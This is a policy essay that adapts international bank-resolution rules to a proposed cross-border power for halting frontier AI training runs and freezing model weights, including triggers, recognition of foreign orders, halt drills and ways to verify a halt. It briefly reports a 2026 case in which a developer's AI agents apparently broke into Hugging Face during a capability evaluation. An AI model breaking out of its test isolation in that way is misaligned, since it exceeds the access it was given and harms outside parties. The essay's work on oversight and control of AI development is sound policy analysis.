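A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has equity of 5. If bad loans reduce its assets to 97, it is still solvent, but lenders may already be refusing to renew their loans to it. If the authority steps in at this point, the bank's remaining equity of 2 can absorb further losses. If the authority waits until the assets are worth 90, creditors have lost 5, and a rushed sale would probably cost them more.

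The FSB asks for "clear standards or suitable indicators" to guide the decision to use the powers, but it doesn't say how close to failure a bank has to be. States have written very different standards and indicators. The FSB found in its 2016 review that national conditions use one or more of three kinds of test.

The most common condition for using the powers is a test of failure, which all 24 jurisdictions had in some form. Indonesia, Korea, Mexico and Russia named specific capital levels. Others had officials judge whether the bank was failing or likely to fail, and in twelve jurisdictions the wording was in some way forward-looking. The review warned that the closer such a test comes to actual insolvency, the less certain it is that the authority can act in time.

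Seventeen jurisdictions had a public-interest test, which could cover financial stability, public confidence in the banks or the protection of depositors. In eleven of them it was an additional requirement. In five it could justify action alone, without any finding that the bank was failing. Jurisdictions still adjust this test. In December 2024, for instance, Hong Kong's monetary authority proposed adding a public-interest criterion to its law to give officials more flexibility in different kinds of crisis.

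Nine jurisdictions also required the authority to find that no private rescue or ordinary supervisory measure would restore the bank in a reasonable time, and to limit its own measures to what their purpose required.

The euro area divides these decisions between institutions. The European Central Bank is mainly responsible for deciding whether a large bank is failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the resolution authority for those banks, decides whether a private solution exists and whether resolution is in the public interest. The Board sends its plan to the European Commission, and the plan takes effect 24 hours later unless the Commission or the Council objects. An AI law could similarly have technical experts judge the danger and a separate body decide whether a halt is the right response.

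The review concluded that divergence between national tests "risks impeding coordinated resolution action" when a bank operates in several countries. One authority may be able to act on a likely failure while another has to wait for a default. During that wait, creditors in the second country can withdraw their money.

Identical wording would not remove the difficulty, because officials may not know how much cash a bank has left. Customers can withdraw deposits within hours, so the authority's latest figures may be out of date. The moment of failure is then clear only afterwards. A forward-looking test helps only if officials are willing to use it. After Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss government proposed letting its supervisor intervene earlier.

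All three tests could be adapted for AI, with a test of danger replacing the test of failure. The public interest test would cover users who depend on a model as well as people it might harm. The necessity test would require the authority to consider milder measures first, such as better isolation during testing or a limited release. The word "likely" matters even more for AI than for banks because it lets the authority act early. A late bank resolution costs creditors money, but a late halt may achieve almost nothing if the developer has finished the model and copies of the weights exist.

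### What could count as evidence of danger

An AI authority could consider the compute used to train a model, the model's measured capability, a serious incident or the developer's own declaration that the model has crossed a threshold, rather than the accounts used to assess a bank.

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on compute, which is fairly easy to count and can be known before anyone has used the model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies from 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings duties such as reporting and risk management, but does not lead to a halt. If compute were used to trigger halt orders, it would catch a very large model with harmless uses and miss a smaller one built with better methods. It also does not indicate what many copies of a finished model might do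 together.

Measured capability indicates the danger much more directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets two levels for cyber and other capabilities. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cyber, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit serious weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help.

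Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A model may do better with better tools or more time, so a poor result does not prove that it lacks an ability. Testing also requires a model to test, although developers can examine intermediate versions saved during training. Testing a dangerous ability also creates risk, as the Hugging Face case below illustrates.

A serious incident is the easiest ground for a halt to defend in court because the harm has already happened, but the halt then comes too late for those harmed. A halt may also be the wrong remedy. If an ordinary model did damage because its developer isolated it carelessly, stopping all of that developer's training would be excessive. A threshold of deaths or large financial losses would also exclude the near misses that give the most useful warning.

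The developer's own declaration has the advantage of coming from the people who know the model best. But bank managers rarely announce early that their bank is failing, and a developer's managers would have even less reason to declare that a profitable model had reached a threshold if doing so could stop its release. The company also writes the definitions and can change them. Terms differ between companies too. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its framework "critical capability levels", whereas OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two. An international standard would need common definitions before it could attach consequences to these declarations.

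### How much time a compute threshold leaves

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. "Effective" means the rate after allowing for time the chips spend waiting for data or for one another. Together they perform:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that rate the run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after just under 3 days. It reaches 10²⁶ after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

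Suppose the law requires notice once a run passes 10²⁵ and allows a halt once it passes 10²⁶. The authority has 26 days between the two thresholds, or 12 after notice if the developer takes the two weeks it may be allowed to file. In that time officials have to check the figures, test an intermediate version of the model, hear from the developer and deliver an order to the data centre. If the tests take two weeks, the run passes 10²⁶ before officials have decided whether to halt it.

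Faster chips make this worse. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the same number of chips reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 12 days, before the two-week deadline for the notice. If the developer planned to finish at 10²⁶, an order issued at that point would be too late to stop the training, but it could still restrict the use and copying of the model.

The sensible solution is to require notice before training begins. Developers have to reserve chips and electricity in advance for a run of this size, so they know roughly how large it will be. With 60 days' notice, the authority in this example would have 89 days before the run reached 10²⁶. A developer might understate its plans, so the law could require a new notice before a run exceeds the notified amount. Advance notice would force developers to disclose commercially sensitive plans, which officials would have to keep confidential.

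Even 89 days is short for an authority that knows nothing about the developer. Euro-area officials can put a resolution plan into effect in a day because they have usually spent years preparing for that bank's failure. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for starting an assessment than for justifying an order.

### Two events of 2026

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a hard case for any of these triggers because it happened during a developer's own evaluation. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage.

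The other event involved no known harm. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. OpenAI says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group can use the full capabilities.

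The table shows what an authority would have learned from each trigger in these cases, and when. The compute entries are inferences from the probable size of leading models in 2026.

| Trigger | Intrusion into Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably a warning while the models were in training, with no sign of what the agents would do later | Probably a warning during training, as for other leading models |
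| Measured capability | Too late if it relied on this test, since the intrusion happened during it | By 7 August, if the law required OpenAI to share its results |
| Serious incident | 16 July for the break-in, 20 July for the likely source | Nothing, because the designation did not depend on harm |
| Developer's declaration | No declaration at the Critical level before the event | 1 September, or 7 August if a declared possibility counts |

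None of the four would clearly have prevented the intrusion. An incident trigger could have stopped similar tests after 20 July, and possibly earlier if OpenAI had identified its agents sooner. To prevent the first intrusion, an authority would have needed rules about the test itself, such as independent checks on isolation before a developer runs large numbers of agents with cyber tools. Those rules belong in ordinary supervision. A halt power could support them if the law treated a breach of isolation as an incident, even if it harmed no outsider, and required the developer to report it within hours.

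Astra is a better case for a declaration trigger, but it also shows why such a trigger should not be automatic. By 1 September, OpenAI's own finding would have met a test of danger. It is harder to judge whether a halt was necessary. An authority could reasonably decide that a limited release was enough if the restrictions on the released version work, but officials had two days to find out whether they do before customers gained access. A law that stopped every model at the Critical level would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to keep saying that it could not rule that level out.

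This suggests that different triggers should lead to different decisions. A developer planning a run above a compute threshold would have to give notice and submit to tests. After a declaration, a worrying test result or a breach of isolation, the authority could order a short halt while it gathered evidence. To order a longer halt, it would have to find that serious danger was likely and that milder measures would not be enough.

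Such a test gives officials more discretion than a fixed number, and a hostile government could abuse that discretion. The Basel Committee requires documented and verifiable evidence for any departure from the scores, and it would be reasonable to require the same for an AI order. This requirement would not satisfy a developer that distrusts the people assessing the evidence, which is one more reason to let a court lift the order.

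States would also need to agree on the wording. In Astra's case, a government whose law required only a likely danger could have acted on 7 August. A government whose law required a declared threshold would have had to wait until 1 September, and one whose law required actual harm could not have acted on the designation.

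## How one state's measures take effect in another

Even if every state had the same powers and triggers, an order issued in one state would not bind anyone in another. If an authority transfers a failing bank's business to a new owner, a foreign court may still treat the old bank as the owner of the loans and buildings in the court's country, and local creditors may try to seize them. KA 7, 8 and 9 deal with this problem. They distinguish the home authority, which belongs to the state that supervises a banking group as a whole, from the host authorities of the other states where the group operates.

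### The rules of KA 7

Under KA 7.1, an authority's legal mandate should "empower and strongly encourage" it to seek a joint solution with foreign authorities wherever possible. Such a mandate eases the conflict of duties that Lehman's insolvency officials faced, but it does not oblige an authority to agree to anything.

Under KA 7.2, a state's law should not trigger automatic action when another state intervenes in a firm. Authorities plan to resolve many large banks through "single point of entry", a strategy described in FSB (2013) in which one authority uses its powers on the parent company alone. The parent's owners and creditors absorb the losses, and the subsidiaries stay open. If a host's law closed the local subsidiary as soon as the parent entered resolution, it would destroy the business that the strategy is meant to save, and depositors in other countries would have good reason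 to withdraw their money. KA 7.2 still allows a host to act at its own discretion if cooperation fails and its domestic stability requires it.

KA 7.3 gives the host powers over the local branches of foreign firms. The host can use these powers to support the home authority, for example by ordering the transfer of local property to a bridge institution that the home authority has set up. In exceptional cases, the host can also act alone if the home authority does nothing or takes too little account of the host's financial stability, but it should notify and consult the home authority first.

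KA 7.4 forbids discrimination against creditors because of their nationality, the location of their claim or the place where it is payable. A host state that expects the home state to pay its own citizens first will probably seize whatever assets it can.

KA 7.5 calls for "transparent and expedited processes" to give effect to foreign measures. A host state can give a foreign measure local legal force by recognising it, or can take its own supporting measure with the same result. Either way, the home authority should quickly gain control of the firm's branch, subsidiary shares or assets in the host state. The host may make its help conditional on fair treatment of creditors in the foreign proceeding.

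### Standing groups and agreements for each firm

These rules contain little about who should contact whom when a bank is failing. Under KA 8, crisis management groups handle that. They bring together supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit guarantee schemes from the home state and the main host states.

KA 9 adds a written cooperation agreement for each firm. The agreement sets out the authorities' roles before and during a crisis and describes in some detail how measures such as bail-in would work across borders. Top officials meet at least once a year to review the strategy. The authorities should disclose that the agreement exists, but they can keep its contents confidential.

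Under the FSB's guidance on these agreements, the home authority promises to alert the other authorities without undue delay and to try to avoid causing instability abroad. The host authorities promise not to pre-empt the home authority, but they keep the right to act if it fails to act effectively. The parties decide how far the agreement binds them.

Such agreements were slow to appear. In April 2013, the FSB told the G20 that every global systemic firm had a crisis management group, although two of the groups had no foreign members, and that the authorities had not yet concluded any cooperation agreements. It said part of the difficulty was legal, because few authorities could use their powers over a foreign firm's local operations to support a foreign authority. An authority without that power has little to promise in an agreement. States that wanted similar agreements for AI would probably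 have to pass their halt laws first.

### Why recognition remains hard

The same report found that most members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) lacked fast, transparent procedures for giving effect to foreign measures. It is difficult to say how many have them now, because the FSB's yearly table of national bank regimes covers eight elements of the standard but not the recognition of foreign measures.

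*Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions* (Guo, 2020), a doctoral thesis on EU, US and Chinese law, gives the most detailed account of the legal gaps. China relied on a single article of its bankruptcy law, which requires a treaty or reciprocity and allows refusal on several grounds of public policy. The EU had a modern administrative procedure, but its rules did not settle whether a foreign administrator could act in Europe or whether a foreign freeze on payments would apply there. The US procedure for foreign insolvencies did not cover foreign banks with American branches and left most forms of help to the judge's discretion.

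Guo offers two explanations. Some governments do not want to cooperate because they would rather protect their own financial system in a crisis. Others are willing but wrote inadequate laws because the international standard is too general to guide legislators. For the willing governments, Guo drafts ten principles that are more specific than the standard. Under these, a host should not demand reciprocity, and it should not refuse to give effect to a foreign measure merely because national laws differ. It could still refuse in order to protect its financial stability or public finances, but those grounds should be interpreted narrowly.

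A treaty could bind both home and host states, but no treaty on bank resolution existed when Guo wrote. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments explicitly excludes bank resolution.

Britain has one of the clearer procedures. Section 89H of the *Banking Act 2009* (2009) requires the Bank of England, once it has notice of a foreign resolution action, to recognise it, refuse it or recognise part of it. The Bank of England's *International co-ordination* explains that the action must be broadly comparable to a British resolution in its aims and expected results, and that the finance ministry has to approve the decision. The Bank may then refuse only for one of five reasons:

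- recognition would harm British financial stability;
- the Bank needs to act itself against the firm's British branch;
- British creditors would receive worse treatment than similar creditors abroad;
- recognition would have material costs for the public finances;
- recognition would breach human rights law.

By April 2026 the Bank of England had made only one such decision, which concerned PrivatBank, a Ukrainian bank that had borrowed through four loans governed by English law. Ukraine converted the loans into shares in December 2016, and the Bank recognised the conversion on 14 May 2021 through *The PrivatBank Recognition of Third Country Resolution Action Instrument 2021* (2021). Because the Bank acts only after it receives notice, the gap of more than four years does not measure the procedure's speed, and the case provides no evidence that the procedure can work over a weekend. The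 Bank advises foreign authorities to contact it before they act and to discuss recognition as part of routine planning.

A government can also suspend the procedure for political reasons. Since December 2022, British sanctions regulations on Russia have excluded the duty to decide in the cases they cover. A government with a legal duty to recognise foreign AI halts could just as easily disapply it for a rival state.

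### Contract clauses as a substitute for statute

While legislation lagged, regulators turned to contracts. The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) treat statutes as the main solution, but describe contractual recognition as critical until states pass those statutes and useful afterwards.

The most urgent problem was the early termination of derivatives, such as interest-rate swaps. Suppose a German and an American bank sign a swap under English law, and the American bank enters resolution. US authorities can suspend the German bank's right to end the contract, but an English court might not apply the suspension. If many trading partners ended their contracts at once, the resolution could fail.

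The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association, publishes the standard contract for these trades. According to ISDA (2015), regulators from Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States asked it in November 2013 to change that contract. The resulting Resolution Stay Protocol amends a signatory's existing contracts with every other signatory. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2014) explains, a signatory may end a contract only to the extent that the failing bank's home regime would allow if home law governed the contract. In the example, the German bank would have to respect the American suspension but could still terminate if the American bank stopped paying.

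Eighteen of the largest dealers signed the protocol in November 2014. Mayer Brown cites an FSB estimate that contractual or statutory suspensions then covered more than 90 per cent of those banks' privately negotiated derivatives trading. A 2015 version extended the protocol to securities lending and similar transactions. Its first signatories included 21 major banks (ISDA 2015), and by November 2024 it had 400 parties.

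Investment funds had less reason to sign, since they would give up a right and gain little. Regulators responded by requiring the banks they supervised to obtain the clause from their customers, and ISDA (2016) published a separate protocol to help the wider market comply. A home state could therefore extend its measures abroad by regulating its own banks, without any authority over their foreign customers.

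AI regulators could copy this quite directly. A home state could forbid its developers to rent computers abroad unless the contract required the data-centre operator to carry out the home authority's halt orders. Only a few operators can support a frontier training run, so the negotiations would be manageable. The clause would also protect operators from breach-of-contract claims when they complied.

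A contract clause requiring a halt would be a weaker tool than the bank clause. A suspension of termination rights works as long as the trading partner does nothing, whereas a halt requires the operator to act, possibly against the wishes of a large customer. A contract also cannot override a host government's order to keep the computers running.

### The FSB's work in 2025

The bank failures of 2023, including that of Credit Suisse, led the Financial Stability Board to re-examine the cross-border rules. It set up a task force on bail-in, chaired by Jenny Traille of the FDIC, which brings together resolution authorities and market regulators. Converting a bank's bonds into shares during a bail-in is complicated when investors in several countries hold the bonds. The new shares may fall under foreign securities laws, foreign courts may have to recognise the conversion, and the systems that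 record ownership have to cancel the bonds and deliver the shares. The task force is looking for common solutions to these problems.

The FSB also surveyed its members about host authorities outside the crisis management groups. Communication within the groups was generally effective in 2023, but authorities outside them had some difficulty with the timing, content and channels of the information they received. Guidance from 2015 already provided for home and host authorities to assess together whether a firm mattered to a country outside the firm's group, but few hosts had used it.

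Confidentiality agreements and contact channels worked when authorities had arranged them before the crisis. Host authorities in earlier time zones may need information first, because their markets open while the home authority is still explaining what it has done. Some authorities invited outsiders to the groups as observers, but members may speak less candidly when more people are present.

The FSB plans no major changes to its resolution standards in 2026 because it believes recent events show gaps in execution rather than policy. Guo's criticism that the rules are too general to guide legislators is hard to reconcile with that view. States have no old insolvency law to build on for AI, so drafters would be wise to follow Guo and write detailed recognition rules.

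### Home and host authorities for AI

The natural home authority for AI is the halt authority of the state where the developer's controlling company is based, because it can reach the managers, the staff and usually most of the money. The main hosts would be the states where the developer trains its models and where it or its suppliers store copies of the weights. States whose hospitals or companies only use a released model would resemble the hosts outside a bank's crisis management group. They would need warning but would have little to switch off.

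Ownership of the data centre complicates this division. If a cloud company from the home state runs the data centre abroad, the home authority can give orders to that company as well as to the developer. If the owner is local, the home authority depends much more on the host.

For the leading American developers, home and host are often the same state. Their best-known large training sites are in the United States, including xAI's in Memphis, OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, and the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Some capacity is moving abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Released models are more widely spread, because cloud companies run copies in many countries to serve local customers. Developers don't publish complete lists of where they train models or store weights,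 so a crisis management group would have to obtain this information in confidence.

A host could also have far more practical power than it has in banking. A foreign branch is usually a small part of a bank, but one data centre may hold an entire training run. If the home authority did nothing because it was proud of its leading developer, a host with powers like those in KA 7.3 could stop the run alone. It could also threaten to do so in an unrelated trade dispute. The duty to notify and consult the home authority would therefore matter more than it does in banking. However, a host with evidence of immediate danger should be able to act first and consult afterwards.

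### A halt across three states

Suppose a developer is based in state A, trains a model in a data centre in state B and keeps a copy of the weights in state C. The copy is a recent checkpoint, good enough to use or to train further. The data centre has the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, which perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The run has reached 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a planned 10²⁶ when A's authority decides to halt it. The time left is:

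2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or just under 6 days

The developer can finish the model if B takes a week to decide whether to recognise A's order, but the run stops at about 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if B acts within two days.

C has much less time. Weights of one terabyte take only some 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An order in C that arrives the day after A announces the halt may lock one copy while another is already elsewhere. A workable halt would therefore go roughly as follows:

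1. A's authority tells its counterparts in B and C, in confidence, which run and which copies the order covers, what the evidence is and at what hour the order takes effect.
2. At that hour, C orders the storage company to block all use, copying and deletion of the weights and to preserve its access records.
3. At the same hour, B orders the data-centre operator to stop the run, save a final checkpoint and lock it together with the earlier ones.
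4. A serves its order on the developer, which must stop the run from its own side and disclose any other copies.
5. Officials in B and C check that the operator and the storage company have complied, and report to A.

If the developer obeys, its engineers can stop the run from A in minutes, and B and C only have to verify that it has stopped. The host powers are needed when the developer defies the order, someone else controls the computers, or other governments want proof.

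B and C could each fail A in two ways, by lacking the legal power or by refusing to use it.

| State | It has no power to act | It refuses to act |
|---|---|---|
| B (training) | A can punish the developer and rely on any clause in the operator's contract. A defiant developer can still finish the run in under six days. | B's government can order the operator to continue. A is left with outside pressure, such as stopping supplies of chips or closing its market to the operator. |
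| C (weights) | A can order the developer to lock the copy, but cannot verify that it has. | Anyone with access in C can run the model on a small cluster, or train it further with enough chips. A halt in B does not prevent this. |

B may refuse without being hostile. It may think the alarm is false, its ministries may be waiting for the model, or its law may require a hearing that takes longer than the run. When one host fails to cooperate, a bank's home authority can usually still save something because the rest of the group continues to operate, but an AI halt can lose most of its value if a single copy in one state is not halted.

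A can best protect itself by acting before an emergency. It could allow its developers to train or store weights only in states that have the necessary powers and have agreed to use them. Developers would then have a commercial reason to ask host governments for a halt law, since a state without one could not compete for their data centres.

### Automatic or discretionary halts

KA 7.2, which advises against laws that trigger automatic action in response to another state's intervention, may need to be reversed for AI. In banking, an automatic reaction abroad spreads the damage, but the home authority in an AI halt wants other states to stop the work too. If host states take time to deliberate, the developer can move its work to the slowest of them.

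The problem gets worse as more states host copies of a model. If ten states hold copies, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten act in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The odds are better for training, because few states have enough chips to continue a frontier run. An automatic rule is therefore more valuable for weights than for training.

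The standard also leaves more room for automatic measures than KA 7.2 suggests. KA 4.3 allows the brief suspension of termination rights to be automatic within a state. The ISDA protocol extends that suspension to contracts under foreign law without a decision by a host authority. States and banks have accepted an automatic measure when it is short, preserves the existing position and leaves the final decision to someone else.

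One good reason not to go further is the risk of false alarms. A mistake by one authority would stop work in every participating state, and no host would have checked the evidence. If five home authorities could each trigger such a halt, and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be about 23 per cent. An authority might also hesitate to issue an order when it should if it knew the order would stop work everywhere.

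Governments could also misuse the mechanism. A state that could halt foreign developers' work would be tempted to slow its competitors. Limiting each authority to developers based in its own state would remove most of that temptation, but a government could still punish a domestic company that had displeased it. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models, which was issued without a published finding, shows why other states might not want to enforce every such order without reviewing it first.

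Loss of sovereignty is probably the hardest objection to answer. Under an automatic rule, officials whom B's voters did not choose could close part of a data centre in B. Some constitutions may not permit this, and governments that have funded a data centre will dislike it even where it is lawful. The limit to home developers helps here too, because a foreign authority could stop only runs in B by companies from its own state, not runs by B's own developers.

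A short automatic freeze followed by a discretionary decision seems the best compromise. If a home authority halted one of its own developers, every participating state would have to freeze the named training run and all unreleased copies of the weights for 72 hours. During that time, each host state would receive the evidence and decide whether to continue the freeze under its own law. It could refuse on a short list of grounds, as the Bank of England can. The automatic freeze would not apply to services that people already use.

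A mistaken 72-hour freeze would be fairly cheap. Idling the 100,000 chips would cost 14.4 million dollars if each rents for 2 dollars an hour, and the run could resume from its last checkpoint. The home state should pay that sum if its order proves baseless, which would also discourage careless or malicious orders. If hosts repeatedly declined to continue an authority's freezes, participants could stop giving its orders automatic effect.

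The freeze would still not reach states outside the arrangement. A developer that expected a halt could keep a spare copy of its weights in one of them, and the participants' procedures could not retrieve it. Home authorities would therefore have to control exports of unreleased weights at all times, which would intrude on ordinary business much more than a three-day freeze.

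## Planning, information and testing

A 72-hour freeze would achieve little if officials spent the first two days finding out which computers and model copies it covered. Bank authorities face the same problem when they take over a failing group on a Friday evening and need to know by Monday which subsidiary runs its payment system. KA 10, 11 and 12 cover the necessary preparation: writing plans, checking that they would work, and making sure the right people can get the information.

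### The firm's plan and the authority's plan

KA 11 requires two plans. The firm's senior managers write the recovery plan, which sets out how they would save the firm while it is still viable, for example by selling subsidiaries, raising capital or suspending dividends. It also lists the warning signs that would trigger these measures. The resolution authority writes the resolution plan, for use if recovery fails. This plan identifies the functions that must continue, the ways of preserving them, the data the authority would need and the obstacles it expects. Managers must supply the information, but FSB guidance allows the authority to withhold some or all of the finished plan from them.

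The home authority leads work on the group-wide plan, and host authorities see the parts that affect their territory. Recovery and resolution plans both need updating at least once a year, and sooner if the firm's business or structure changes materially. Neither may rely on taxpayers' money. A plan does not bind the authority, which can choose another course in a crisis, as the Swiss authorities did with Credit Suisse in 2023.

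The quality of a plan depends on the firm's records. KA 12.2 requires the firm to keep an inventory of its main information systems and to show that it can produce the essential data quickly, for example within 24 hours. KA 11.7 also requires that the firm's key service contracts not end merely because it enters resolution.

Under KA 10, authorities regularly assess whether a firm's resolution plan is feasible, given the firm's structure, its data and the laws of the states involved. They also assess whether the plan is credible, which depends on how carrying it out would affect the financial system and the wider economy. An authority may have every power it needs to close a bank and still not dare to use those powers because of these effects. The assessment ends with a list of changes and deadlines.

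KA 10.5 lets authorities enforce that list. After considering the effect on a firm's continuing business, they can require it to change its business practices, structure or organisation to make resolution simpler and cheaper. For instance, they can make it move a vital function into a separate company that is shielded from problems elsewhere in the group. This power is strong because it applies to a healthy bank that has broken no rule. Not every state has it in full. Supervisors in Argentina, China, Mexico and some other states have some powers of this kind, but the Financial Stability Board notes that the permitted purposes and circumstances vary.

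### The tenth round of assessments

Every two years, the home resolution authorities of the G-SIBs report on how ready each bank is for resolution. The Financial Stability Board calls this the resolvability assessment process. The tenth round, published in January 2026, covered the 29 banking groups on the G-SIB list at the end of 2024. Each home authority discusses its findings with the bank's crisis management group, but it is partly judging its own preparations. The published summary names no bank and gives no grades, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

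The crisis management groups were broadly satisfied with the banks' progress, particularly with the amount of capital and debt available for a bail-in. Banks had also become better at estimating how much cash they would need in resolution, and some could now report their liquidity in under two days. Many had tested important parts of their plans, including bail-in, the winding down of a trading business and continued access to payment and clearing systems. Some authorities had run crisis simulations with their foreign counterparts.

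Cross-border bail-in and the orderly winding down of derivatives and trading portfolios were still weak. Authorities also wanted some banks to do more to keep services running during resolution and to restructure afterwards. Banks have tested winding down a trading business, which may be how the authorities found the weakness there.

More than 14 years after the FSB adopted the standard, most of the progress has been on steps a bank can take by itself, such as issuing debt or building a reporting system. The harder steps tend to depend on foreign courts, investors and trading partners. If AI followed the same pattern, developers would learn to stop their own systems on command well before several states could carry out a joint halt.

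### What a simulation exercise tests

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, distinguishes between tests, simulations and dry runs in its *Handbook on Simulation Exercises for Resolution Authorities* (2025). A test measures part of a system against fixed requirements, a simulation imitates a crisis so that people can practise, and a dry run combines the two. The simplest exercises are discussions, such as desktop exercises, in which participants go through mock documents step by step without carrying out the procedure.

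The most demanding exercise for large euro-area banks is the drill, described by the Single Resolution Board (SRB) in its *Operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025). A bank knows from its three-year testing programme which quarter a drill will take place in. Its resolution team learns the date 24 hours ahead, and the staff who take part get no warning. They must write the necessary documents during the drill, although they may use templates. If they depart from the written procedure, the bank must record the departure, justify it and set a date for any correction. Officials who attend may not answer questions, but they can change the scenario halfway through.

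A drill therefore tests whether particular people can carry out particular steps, with the data they have, in the time the plan allows. In dry runs, the SRB lets a bank skip the time it would spend waiting for others, as long as the bank reports this, so a drill may reveal nothing about how long a foreign court would take. The SRB also reserves drills for mature procedures and wants them to disrupt ordinary business as little as possible. No drill can show whether a minister would give the order.

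The usefulness of a test also depends on what managers do with the results. According to EBA (2026), the more mature banks spread dry runs over several years to cover the various parts of their recovery plans, and report the lessons to senior management.

### A halt plan for an AI developer

Dividing the planning between two authors would suit AI. A developer would write a plan for stopping its own work when a test goes wrong, and an authority would write a halt plan for the case where the developer can't or won't stop. The authority's plan should be short and limited to what an official would need to deliver a halt order in the middle of the night. The FDIC narrowed its planning for large American banks in a similar way in April 2025, to the information it would need to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly while looking for a buyer.

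The plan would have four main entries, each with the names of a person who can stop the activity and that person's deputy. The table is an illustration.

| Entry in the halt plan | Who can act | What a drill would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters: location, owner, number of chips, current runs | The data centre's shift manager and the developer's engineer for the run | Time from the order to a stopped run with a saved checkpoint |
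| Copies of the weights: every storage site, including checkpoints and backups | The storage administrator at each site | Time until every site has blocked use and copying |
| Running agents: their tasks, tools and accounts | The developer's operations staff and the owners of the outside accounts | Whether any agent still acts after the stop |
| Critical customers: the service that depends on the model and its substitute | The service managers at the developer and the customer | Whether the substitute takes over, and how well it works |

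The bank timetable is too slow for halting AI. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 chips, a 24-hour wait for information would let the run add about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone could copy the weights in 13 minutes. The developer would therefore have to keep the inventory continuously current. Annual updates would not be enough, but the FSB's rule on material changes would require updates in between if the law counted every new cluster, frontier model and critical customer as a material change.

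In a drill modelled on the SRB's, the authority would send the developer an order marked as an exercise, on a day that only a few people knew about in advance. Engineers would pause a real training run and save a checkpoint. Storage staff would lock a dummy file as large as the weights, and operations staff would shut down a set of agents in a test environment. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, pausing the whole cluster for an hour would cost about 200,000 dollars, not counting the time needed to restart. That seems acceptable once or twice a year. Exercises involving customers' services would have to begin with discussion and then use a copy of the service, because a test should not cut off a real customer such as a hospital.

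Suppose that in a test the run stops after 20 minutes, but one storage site takes three hours because the only engineer with access is on a plane. The developer can fix this by giving a second person access. It would be worse if the test showed that the training cluster also serves hospitals, so that nobody could cut its power without cutting them off. The authority would then need a power like KA 10.5 to make the developer move the two kinds of work to separate sites.

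Developers would have reason to fear this power because it would let officials redesign their systems outside an emergency. The law could limit it to faults revealed by a drill or an assessment, and let the developer propose a remedy first. Indonesia's deposit insurer has a roughly similar power and may require banks to devise and carry out measures to remove an obstacle. Officials could also order changes that make a system less secure. A single control that stops everything is convenient in a drill, but it would be an attractive target for an attacker, so an authority should be slow to order one.

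### Proving that a halt is in force

Most of what happens in a bank resolution is visible from outside. The bank has a new owner or new shareholders, and depositors can see whether they have their money. But nobody can tell by looking at a data centre from outside whether it has stopped training. The home authority can put an official inside, but other governments that are holding back their own developers will want independent evidence that training has stopped. The Key Attributes contain nothing that closely matches this kind of verification.

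Chip inventories are the usual starting point. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech inventory in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and their supply chain is fairly easy to monitor. Inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, which is consistent with the high grades Barnett and colleagues gave these methods in July 2025.

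An inventory shows where the chips are, but not how they are being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides in Article VII for measuring a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

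Such measurements prove more for some kinds of halt than for others. If each chip and its cooling use one kilowatt, the cluster in the example draws 100 megawatts, and a complete shutdown would show clearly on the electricity meter. If the same chips may go on serving customers, inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult from power use alone when a well-resourced state wants to hide something. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like.

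They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group and only a very slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, and existing equipment would need only small changes.

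On-chip reporting would require less access. A chip could prove roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since response times depend on distance. A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip to record samples of its memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Barnett and colleagues still graded on-chip methods "low" in July 2025. Scher is an author of both papers, so the assessments are not independent.

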